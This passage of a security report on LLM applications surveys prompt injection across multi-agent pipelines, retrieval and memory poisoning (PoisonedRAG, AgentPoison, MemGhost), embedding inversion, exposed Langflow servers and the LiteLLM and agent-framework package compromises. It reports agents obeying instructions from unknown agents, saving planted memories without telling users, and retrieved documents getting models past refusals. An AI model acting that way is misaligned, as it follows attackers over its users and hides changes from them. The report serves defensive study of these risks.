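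The researchers repeated their seven attacks on an open-source bookshop with about two million reviews. All of them worked without the defenses, and at least one defense stopped each. Rewriting took about two milliseconds per query, while the second model added about 0.4 seconds, or 8 to 20% of the response time. However, the researchers had designed the defenses for these same attacks. They also acknowledge that a second model is open to injection through the text it inspects. Permissions and rewriting don't have this weakness because they don't depend on a model's judgment.

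### Obedience and harm

Some of this is out of date. LangChain later moved the SQL chain out of its core library, and in April 2026 Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that similar prompts failed on newer models. But they didn't try to improve the prompts, and the plainest version had already failed on GPT-3.5 once the prompt contained a rule against it.

Better resistance to injection also does not prevent the first three attacks. A model that follows its user perfectly will still copy out a table if the user asks and no one has forbidden it. In the ticketing application, Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused every request to probe the server's network ports, but it fetched private user records in seven of ten attempts and made unauthorized changes in all ten. The researchers had deliberately left the application's tool unrestricted.

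The chance that an attack does harm is a product of three terms:

P(harm) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model obeys, if it does) × P(system carries it out, if the model obeys)

Injection benchmarks keep two probabilities close to 1, that the injected instruction reaches the model and that the resulting action goes through, so that they can measure how often the model obeys. An operator can lower both. If a shop's assistant searches old support tickets, an instruction in one of them to refund a coffee machine reaches the model only when a search returns that ticket. Code that checks who placed the order would block the refund even if the model obeyed. Without that check, the shop depends on how often the model obeys injected instructions, especially over repeated attempts.

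### Messages between agents

Suppose the shop divides the work among three agents. One reads emails and tickets, a second, the manager, decides what to do, and a third issues refunds. The attacker's instruction in the teapot ticket can then pass through all three.

| Agent | How the instruction arrives | What it looks like in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | In a ticket returned by the search tool | Outside data |
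| Manager | In the reader's summary | A report from another part of the system |
| Refund agent | In the manager's request | An order to carry out |

The text is still untrusted at the end, but it is now in a different part of the prompt, and models give some parts more weight than others. The refund agent might ignore every instruction in a tool result and still pay for the coffee machine, because the order comes from the manager, which it is supposed to follow. A benchmark that plants text in the tool results of one agent at a time would not reveal this problem.

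How the agents are connected determines how far an injected instruction can spread. In a chain, each agent passes text only to the next, and a summary along the way may drop the instruction. A manager agent can pass it to every agent it directs. If agents share state, as the nodes of a LangGraph program do, each agent that reads the state may receive the attacker's exact wording. Passing on only fixed fields would keep that wording out in all three arrangements.

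OpenAI has tested how its models respond to messages from agents they don't know. It gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, but no internet access. Messages on the board urged the agent to disclose private information, promise future favors or approve illicit access. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

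OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so 52% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The contrast between the models is still large, and other evidence is consistent with it. In a sample of Sol's runs on very hard hacking problems, 43% of the reasoning records included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them. For Astra, the share was under 4%.

The agents on the message board are more like strangers than teammates. OpenAI notes that none of these measurements covers agents working for the same user within the same program, although it had noticed such agents communicating in internal tests. Orchestration frameworks create that arrangement, so Astra's 0% doesn't necessarily apply to them. An agent on the board should ignore the message, but a refund agent has to act on its manager's messages to issue refunds.

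## Experiments on poisoned and leaking retrieval stores

In most injection experiments, the attacker's text disappears when the trial ends, but text planted in a retrieval store remains. One planted text can reach many other users because the search ranks passages by similarity, not by who wrote them.

Poisoning means planting text in a retrieval store to change a system's later answers or actions. The text doesn't have to contain an instruction. A ticket stating that the shop refunds coffee machines without inspection looks like any other ticket, so a filter that searches for commands would probably miss it.

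### Two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a poisoning attack to succeed. The planted text must rank among the k passages the search returns, and the model must then give the answer the attacker wants. As with injected instructions, the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities.

In a two-dimensional example of retrieval, the question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

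| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passage A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Honest passage B | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| Planted passage | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866 | 0.99 |

With k = 2, the model originally receives A and B. After the attack, it receives the planted passage and A. If B contained the rule that staff must inspect coffee machines, the model no longer receives that rule. It still has A and may detect a contradiction. A second planted passage with the same similarity would push out A as well, leaving the model with only the attacker's text.

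An attacker who can guess the question can easily write a text similar to it. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG starts the planted text with the question and follows it with a false claim written by a model. On one set of questions, planting the question alone succeeded 3% of the time, since the text ranked highly but contained no false claim. Planting the claim alone succeeded 69% of the time, and planting both together succeeded 97% of the time.

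### The first experiments

Zou and colleagues tested three large stores. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, used smaller stores of examples that agents consult before acting.

| Attack | Store | Size | Planted texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | 2,681,468 | 5 per question | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG | Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 5,233,329 | 5 per question | 99% |
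| PoisonedRAG | Web pages (MS MARCO) | 8,841,823 | 5 per question | 91% |
| AgentPoison | Driving decisions | 23,000 | 20 | 57.5% |
| AgentPoison | Wikipedia (StrategyQA) | 10,000 | 4 | 68.5% |
| AgentPoison | Health-record queries | 700 | 2 | 61.6% |

The PoisonedRAG figures are for the model PaLM 2. The attacker couldn't read the store or query the model or the search system, but did know the exact questions. The size of the store offered little protection, because a planted text only has to match the question more closely than the best genuine passages do. But the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so nearly everything the model read was false. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages, and was between 52% and 72% against an agent that could search repeatedly.

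AgentPoison's attacker needed more: access to the internals of the embedding model, and a user request containing a trigger phrase the attacker had chosen. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate above 80%, which matches the rate at which every retrieved example was a planted one (81.2%). The attack had its intended final effect in 62.6% of tests, the average of the last three rows. Some of those effects may have had other causes, because in one configuration a rival attack scored 45.1% on the same measure even though it filled the search results with planted examples only 1.2% of the time.

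Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned LangChain*, ran a smaller experiment on Langchain-Chatchat, a popular application built with LangChain. To get models to produce content their developers had forbidden, they loaded documents containing disguised harmful text and trigger words, then asked ordinary-looking questions that contained the triggers. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 88.56% of attempts for dangerous behavior, 79.04% for misuse of chemicals and 82.69% for discrimination. Direct requests succeeded in 6% to 15% of attempts.

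The researchers supplied the malicious knowledge base and wrote the application's built-in prompts themselves. Their results show that retrieved documents could get around a model's refusals, but not that an outsider could plant them in someone else's store. They acknowledge this and leave the poisoning of legitimate stores to later work. The application rejected text files full of forbidden words but accepted the same material as PDFs, which is still useful for developers to know.

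### More honest text and better ranking

In later experiments, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added more texts with the correct answer to each store. Their paper, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports that this cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. The 62% comes from a different test setup than the original 97%. The added texts were close enough to the questions to be retrieved in place of planted texts. A shop would benefit in the same way if its manual explained its refund rules in several places, but not if it covered them in a single obscure paragraph.

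The wording of the planted text matters too. CorruptRAG, an attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question. The text states that other sources are out of date, which can lead the model to discount the correct passages. In the benchmark with added correct texts, the more fluent version still succeeded 50% of the time.

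In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested the fluent version on GPT-5-mini, with one planted text among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For comparison, Korn also planted a plain false text that didn't discredit other sources or repeat the question. The table covers only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack.

| Design | Plain false text | CorruptRAG text |
|---|---|---|
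| One search for ten passages, one model call | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Program that works through all related articles | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain text reached the top ten for only about 61.5% of questions. When it did, it fooled the single-call system 49.3% of the time. Better retrieval therefore accounts for roughly 19 points of the 51-point gap between the two attacks in the first row. More persuasive wording accounts for the other 33 or so, which a ranking defense alone wouldn't remove.

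The agent did better than the fixed chain here, whereas in the LangChain database experiments the chain had prevented one of the attacks by making only a single query. An agent can look for a second source before it answers, but it can also take more actions if it is fooled. The program in the last row read about 2,600 passages per question, and Korn can't tell whether it resisted the attack because it compared them carefully or because one false passage among so many had little influence. Korn also didn't adapt the attack to each design.

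Many production systems add a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. This is slower than comparing embeddings but picks up more detail. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a reranker on unpoisoned text only. They also appended the question to every candidate, so that a planted text gained no ranking advantage by repeating it. The success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and the success rate of the more rigid version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%.

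They then wrote planted texts in the style that rerankers rank highly, with the answer first and a confident, encyclopedic tone. This brought the success rate back up to 63.0% without access to the reranker. Changing about 1% of the characters, with access to the reranker's internals, raised it to 72.2%. A single planted text of this kind succeeded 58.6% of the time. The generating model was the small Llama 3 8B, and the system answered only 37.4% of questions correctly even without an attack, so a stronger system might resist the attack better.

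Other changes to the search follow the same pattern:

- **Chunking.** If the framework splits a planted document, each chunk may resemble the question less than the whole did. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, divided the similarity of the best chunk by that of the full document. At their smallest chunk size, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for an attack designed to survive splitting. The original PoisonedRAG texts were only about 30 words plus the question, however, and many splitters would have left them whole.
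- **Keyword search.** Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined vector search with keyword matching on 67,941 documents from a security forum. An attack that needed two planted documents to appear together fell from 38% to 0% over 50 trials. Attackers who optimized for both kinds of search succeeded in 20% to 44%. The upper figure is higher than the original 38%, so the protection may disappear once an attacker expects it. On a Wikipedia store, the attack failed in all 25 trials even with vector search alone.
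- **Reasoning models.** According to *DisarmRAG* (2025), ordinary poisoning succeeded less than 31% of the time against models that could correct themselves, such as DeepSeek R1. Tampering with the retriever so that it returned an instruction not to do so raised this above 90%, but few attackers can alter a company's search model.

### Memories that an agent writes

Some agents save user preferences or task outcomes in their own store, then load the relevant notes in later sessions. An attacker without write permission can still add to this store if they can get the agent to write to it.

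In the notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026), the notes loaded at the start of session t are

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session, xₜ is the user's new request and ρ is the retrieval method. A hostile email that the shop's assistant reads in session 3 can therefore leave a note, such as a false payment address, that enters the context in session 9. By then the email itself is gone, so a filter on incoming messages would find nothing, and the note appears to come from the assistant's own records.

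In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, included poisoned memory in a press report on four new kinds of attack on agents. Research published that month by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measures the whole process. The attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback. An attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, says nothing that would alert the user, and later acts on the memory in a new session. For N cases, the success rate is

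(1/N) Σ (saved × unnoticed × acted on)

where each factor is 1 or 0. This is stricter than most injection benchmarks, which end with the first session.

The researchers trained a model called MemGhost to write such emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent. They then tested it on 56 cases not used in training. "Background" means the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, without a user present.

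| Agent and model | Background | User present | User asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Five simple handwritten attacks failed every time on both models. A developer who tested only those would have concluded the agents were safe. MemGhost also succeeded 85.7% of the time in the background when the agents kept their notes in Mem0, a vector store.

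In the last column, the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done. The attack's success rate with GPT-5.4 fell almost to zero because the agent usually mentioned the new memory. It still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the answer and delete it from memory. Nobody has that opportunity with scheduled tasks. A program could instead display every change to memory, which wouldn't rely on the model to report its own actions accurately.

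These results come from one benchmark, made by the team that developed the attack, and the team's practice agent resembled OpenClaw. But other experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), general-purpose attack texts caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories, and warnings in the prompt helped only sometimes.

The way an agent saves memories affects how hard they are to poison. An agent that stores every tool result will store an attacker's text too, while one that extracts only a few facts may discard it. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive such selection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes an earlier attack for needing the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which a simple duplicate check would prevent. However, Zou and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG, because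 a model had worded each planted text differently.

According to Cisco, coding agents such as Claude Code also read memory from ordinary files named MEMORY.md in the user's home directory and project folders. Anyone who can change those files can influence the agent's later advice without first getting a prompt injection past the model.

### Text that reaches the wrong reader

A store can also leak, even without an attacker. In the two-dimensional example, suppose passage A belongs to another customer. Its similarity to the question is still 0.96, so a search without a permission check will put it in the prompt. An employee who asks about pay may get an answer based on a colleague's salary letter, because the indexing program could read every file and the search didn't check who was asking.

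The same thing happens when a software company keeps several customers' documents in one index and a query omits the customer's identifier. The remedy is to restrict the search to documents that the user u may read:

results = top k of {d in the store : u may read d}

If the program finds the k nearest passages before removing forbidden ones, it may have none left, even though a permitted passage ranked just below them. Giving the model everything and telling it to keep some of it secret is worse, because the model may not follow that instruction. The filter's code also has to be sound, as the flaw in Semantic Kernel's vector-store filter shows.

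Summaries complicate access control. If an agent summarizes two tickets and saves the result, only people allowed to read both tickets should be able to read the summary. If a note draws on many documents, few people may be allowed to read it. A memory shared by all customers has the same problem, because the agent may save one customer's details and retrieve them for another.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a method, AC-RAG, that enforces detailed permissions on retrieved text. Researchers seem to have measured leaks to unauthorized users far less than poisoning. An unfiltered search can return another person's document, but it is much less clear how many companies run unfiltered searches.

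### Recovering text from embeddings

A company might think it safe to share embeddings if it keeps the text elsewhere. Early research recovered only the words of a text, without their order. John Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages with a method called vec2text:

1. A trained model guesses the text from the stolen embedding.
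2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. Another trained model compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings nearly match.

This method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted it to commercial embedding models. They used 800 texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. That model had the highest recovery rate of the three they tested, although a different attack might rank them differently.

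Those texts are about the length of a short sentence, whereas a chunk in LangChain's tutorial can have 1,000 characters, so the rates don't show how much of a typical chunk an attacker could recover. The rates also include only exact matches. A reconstruction with one wrong word would count as a failure but might still reveal a diagnosis.

Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Both require the attacker to query the victim's embedding model, which is easy if the model is a public service. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a transferable attack for attackers who can't query the model directly.

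Most vector databases store each chunk of text beside its embedding, so someone who copies the whole database can read the text directly. Inversion, which reconstructs text from embeddings, matters when a company gives only the embeddings to a hosting service, or deletes the documents but keeps the embeddings.

Multiplying every embedding by a secret number c > 0 doesn't help, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, because the attacker can rescale each vector to length 1:

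(c·v) / ‖c·v‖ = v / ‖v‖

Random noise destroys information, but it also changes the similarities that the search depends on. In the earlier example, the similarity scores of the planted passage and passage A differ by only 0.03, so a little noise could reverse their order. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls for stored embeddings, which means protecting them like the text they came from.

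### Controls on the store

Some defenses check the retrieved passages for disagreement. RobustRAG processes the passages separately and combines the results, while TrustRAG groups similar passages and tries to resolve conflicts. In tests by Yang and colleagues, RobustRAG lowered the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and TrustRAG lowered it to 48.0%. The time for 100 questions rose from 3.4 minutes to 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG and 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG. The test was harsh because about four of the five retrieved passages were planted, so any majority vote would have favored the attacker.

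A lower attack success rate can also hide new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without a defense, and found that adding a defense sometimes led to the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, and a defense prevents 20 of those successes but causes 10 new ones, the success rate falls to 30%. This looks like a modest improvement but hides the 10 questions on which the attack succeeded only because of the defense.

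Provenance, a record of where each passage came from, allows a simpler check. If the shop's search considered only passages written by staff, it would exclude the planted passage despite its similarity of 0.99, and the model would read A and B again. The survey lists D-RAG, which applies provenance controls to a store, but the attack experiments described here mostly start with an attacker who can already write to the store, and they don't measure how often restricting write access would have kept that attacker out.

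Such a limit can also make an agent worse at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a 2026 study of memory poisoning, finds that saving and retrieving memories freely improves an agent's work on these tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. The shop could keep its policies in a store that only staff can edit and its old tickets in another. The assistant would take refund rules only from the policies and use the tickets only to see how similar problems were solved. An attacker could still plant a false repair tip in a ticket, but would need a staff account to change the refund rules.

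## Exposed servers, attacks and poisoned packages on live systems

In the poisoning experiments, the researchers wrote the hostile text and usually ran the retrieval store too. Evidence from live systems comes from internet scans, lists of flaws that attackers have used, and discovered malicious code. These systems and victims are real, but the evidence includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported publicly.

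### A count of exposed services

Besides classifying vulnerability records, Wang and colleagues looked for running copies of the affected software. Attackers could exploit 233 of the 529 flaws remotely, and those flaws were spread over 21 projects. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote a fingerprint for each project, such as a web page containing the words "Ollama is running".
2. They looked up the fingerprints in FOFA, a search engine for services connected to the internet, and got 353,211 matches.
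3. They contacted the matches, and 63,243 (17.9%) responded.
4. They read each service's version number, typically from an address that the project provides for this purpose, and compared it with the versions that advisories list as vulnerable.

By this test, 28,870 services (45.6%) had at least one remotely exploitable flaw. Three projects account for 91.6% of them.

| Project | What it does | Live services | Vulnerable | Share |
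|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models on the owner's machine | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface for models | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Dify | Visual builder for LLM applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| The other 18 projects | Various | 23,190 | 2,430 | 10% |

The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to any one project. The vulnerable services averaged between four and five known flaws each, and about 71% of the matches between a service and a flaw were of high or critical severity. Of the matches that threatened models, data, computing power or availability, 62% could let an attacker take the service down, which was the most common danger, and about 36% put model files at risk.

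Wang and colleagues inferred all this from version numbers and didn't test the flaws. A service would still count as vulnerable if the company had repaired its copy without changing the version number, or if it didn't use the vulnerable feature. The researchers acknowledge that their method can produce false matches and miss real ones.

Lists of affected versions can also disagree. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes a flaw for which two such lists exist. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 as affected, while the developer of a public testing tool lists only 1.5.0 to 1.11.4. Someone relying on the second list would treat a server running 1.12.0 as safe, even though IBM lists that version as vulnerable.

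A scan can't count flaws that nobody has reported yet. Wang and colleagues found 987 live Langflow servers and classed at most 40 of them as vulnerable. But the flaws that IBM disclosed in October 2026 go back to version 1.0.0, so most of those servers were presumably already open to attack when they were scanned.

Libraries such as LangChain don't appear in this kind of scan, because they have no network address of their own. None of the eight projects with the most matches is a vector database, so the figures also don't show how many retrieval stores a stranger can reach.

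### Repeated attacks on Langflow

Attackers have repeatedly targeted Langflow, the visual builder in which developers can enter Python code. At the end of October 2026, CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities contained six Langflow flaws, according to The Hacker News.

CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, entered the catalogue on 5 May 2025. Langflow had an endpoint (an address that accepts requests from other programs) that checked whether Python code was valid. It checked functions by defining them without calling them. But Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of its arguments, when it defines the function, so code placed there ran during the check. The endpoint required no login, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on it.

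The fix required a login to reach the endpoint. In 2026, another flaw in the same endpoint, CVE-2026-8481, became known, and CVE-2026-9198 covers that flaw combined with automatic login. When automatic login is on, Langflow makes every visitor a superuser without asking for a password, so the login requirement keeps nobody out. The setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, despite a warning in the code to use it only in development.

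| Flaw | What it allowed | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code without an account | In CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Running code without an account | Attacks on decoy servers, March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Running code by way of automatic login | In CISA's catalogue since August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Running code without an account | Press report, 1 September 2026 |
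| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypassing authentication | Not in the catalogue on 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Running code without an account | Not in the catalogue on 30 October 2026 |

*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) is the press report. At the end of October, CISA's most recent Langflow entry was from August, so CISA had probably not yet added this flaw to its catalogue. A vulnerability's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

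Decoy servers, known as honeypots, show how soon attackers try to exploit a flaw, though not how many real servers they get into. The security company Sysdig ran honeypots with vulnerable copies of Langflow and recorded the first attacks on CVE-2026-33017 about 20 hours after its disclosure. Nobody had yet published code for exploiting it, so the attackers had apparently worked from the advisory. They looked for keys and credentials, which a Langflow server needs for every model provider, database and other service that its workflows connect to.

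The last two flaws in the table both have a severity score of 9.8. Langflow can offer its workflows as tools to other AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. IBM's bulletin describes one way an attacker could run code by exploiting the feature that lists those tools. A module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, already uses the authentication bypass to fetch such a list without credentials, but it doesn't run any code.

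Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, fixed both flaws and turned automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still had both flaws. IBM offered no workaround. On 29 October, it published records for 29 other Langflow flaws.

Repeated patches haven't solved the problem because Langflow, like LangChain's PALChain, is meant to run code. It must still do so for authorized users, so security depends on checking authorization at every endpoint that accepts code or can lead to running it. Requiring a login wasn't enough to prevent one flaw in the October bulletin, which let someone with a low-privileged account get Langflow's built-in assistant to write or submit a component that ran commands on the server (CVE-2026-110193, score 8.8).

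An operator can do more by reducing what an intruder would gain. A Langflow server would be a much less rewarding target when the next flaw appears if it were accessible only from the company's own network, ran in a sandbox and held keys with low spending limits.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

An attacker can compromise systems without finding an open server by changing a library before developers install it. LiteLLM is a library and gateway that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, so the code on GitHub was clean.

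The attackers seem to have gained publishing rights through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy, which attackers had compromised. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to the Trivy break-in on 19 March, five days earlier. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious releases to Trivy's exposure of an API token, which lets its holder publish without a password. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is more tentative, saying only that the project believes the compromise began with Trivy and that a maintainer's account may have been taken over.

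Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts. These files normally list where to find packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list that day, warned that the malware ran every time Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. Version 1.82.7 lacked this file. According to LiteLLM, the malicious code in that version was in the gateway's server module.

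The malware searched the machine for SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to fetch secrets from Amazon's cloud vault, according to PyPI's advisory, reproduced by Schaumann (2026) in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain with a name resembling LiteLLM's. If the malware was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together, it read the whole cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine. The backdoor was disguised as a telemetry service and contacted another server for instructions.

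A bug in the malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM to reach models from several providers, received version 1.82.8 because a plugin in an engineer's code editor depended on the library. The package's startup file launched a second copy of Python to steal data. Each new copy read the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts how an engineer investigated with the help of Claude Code and the company reported the package.

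Without this bug, detection could have taken longer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the attack at all, which goes a little far, since PyPI received 13 reports and security companies routinely scan new packages. When developers discussed the attack on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the thread and the owner's account closed it. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too.

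The two main accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which makes it possible to check. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute:

1,700 × 40 = 68,000

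1,700 × 152 = 258,400

PyPI's longer period of 152 minutes is much more plausible than 40 minutes. Even if every installation during 40 minutes had fetched a malicious version, the total would have been well short of 119,000. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 is about 46% of the usual traffic, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations take the newest version. The rest asked for a specific older version and were unaffected. LiteLLM's official Docker image was also safe because it fixes the version of each package it includes.

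A download isn't the same as a victim, however, since some automated builds run in temporary environments with nothing worth stealing.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

The second case involved Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to Semantic Kernel. Its `agent-framework` package on PyPI is a meta-package that mostly serves to install the framework's other parts. A malicious version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, followed by 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were removed at about 21:20, some 45 minutes after the first upload, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

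Endor Labs detected each release within three minutes, according to its *agent-framework compromised*. The first had nevertheless been up for about half an hour when the second arrived. KBY Technologies reports that the attacker uploaded the second after someone had withdrawn the first. If so, removing the first release did not revoke the attacker's permission to publish.

How the attacker gained publishing access is still unknown. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for Wiz, points to signs of a direct upload. The project's GitHub repository had no matching release, and version 1.26.1 lacked the source archive and matching core package that normally accompany a release. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) notes a maintainer account created the same day. Neither clue shows whether the attacker stole a token, took over an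 account or got in some other way.

In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) confirmed on 25 November that someone had uploaded both versions without authorization, but gave no cause. Microsoft said the malicious code was never in the repository, but it had closed the repository as a precaution and had no date for reopening it.

Like LiteLLM 1.82.8, both versions used a startup file. The second version used new file names, so a company that checked only for the old names would have missed it. The malware collected environment variables whose names contained words such as "TOKEN", "SECRET" or "OPENAI", searched the environments of up to 300 other running programs, and copied up to 60 credential files (80 in the second version).

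It also requested new credentials from Microsoft's Azure cloud. A program running in Azure can often request a temporary token instead of storing a password, and malware on the same machine can make the same request. As SafeDep noted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), changing stored passwords does not affect tokens obtained this way. It isn't clear whether the attacker obtained any. KBY Technologies reports that the security company JFrog found that one type of request was malformed and would have failed.

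This attack was far smaller than the one on LiteLLM. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, so there would normally be fewer than 200 installations of any version in 45 minutes. The attacker also collected the data through a free service for inspecting web requests, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50 requests. These may have come from fewer than 50 machines, since the malware could send a request each time Python started. But a single request from a company's build server could contain working keys to the company's cloud.

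Cleaning up was also awkward because the usual command for uninstalling a Python package starts Python, which would have run the malware again. Taylor advised affected developers to rebuild from a clean image and replace every credential the environment could reach.

### Why attackers want these libraries

Any library, even one for formatting dates, can read the environment variables of the program that loads it. LLM libraries are attractive targets because the machines they run on are likely to hold valuable credentials. A machine with LiteLLM installed probably has keys for several model providers, and one that runs agents may also have access to databases, email accounts and a cloud service. Stolen model keys are immediately valuable because the thief can use the models at the owner's expense.

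Developers can also be running these libraries without having heard of them, because other software installs them as dependencies. FutureSearch's engineer hadn't chosen to install a new version of LiteLLM, and other agent frameworks and MCP servers also depend on it.

Build servers often hold tokens for publishing packages, and PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal these tokens in one compromise and use them to poison further packages. Three days after the LiteLLM releases, malicious versions of telnyx, a library for a communications service, appeared on PyPI and stayed there for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

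Attackers have also published malicious releases of other packages for building agents and workflows. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole the PyPI token for Microsoft's durabletask and used it to publish malicious releases. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026) describes these as likely the work of TeamPCP, which Datadog links to the LiteLLM attack. Read had found no link between the durabletask attack and the one on agent-framework. In June, someone used a stolen token to upload two malicious versions of pantheon-agents, according to Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*.

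### Injected text in real attacks

None of the package attacks with a known cause depended on a model following instructions. Cases of injected text causing harm outside a test are much harder to find.

The clearest candidate appears only as a headline and a fragment on a news aggregator page, Feedbagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents*. The page reports that prompt injection through a GitHub issue led to the compromise of about 4,000 developers' machines via a malicious package on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI.

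The description matches the attack on Cline, a coding assistant, in February 2026. Cline's maintainers used a model that could run commands to sort new issues on GitHub. An instruction in an issue's title could make the model run the attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with files that later builds would reuse, and so reach the token for publishing Cline. Someone published a release that quietly installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The damage was probably modest because OpenClaw is an ordinary program, and 4,000 looks more like a count of downloads than of examined machines.

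The injected instruction in that attack provided only the initial access. The rest was a conventional theft of a publishing token, and the release could affect people who installed it even if they weren't using a model. Classifying the incident by its final stage would put it in the same category as the LiteLLM incident.

EchoLeak is better known, but it was a demonstration. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described how an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's messages and files, leak private data:

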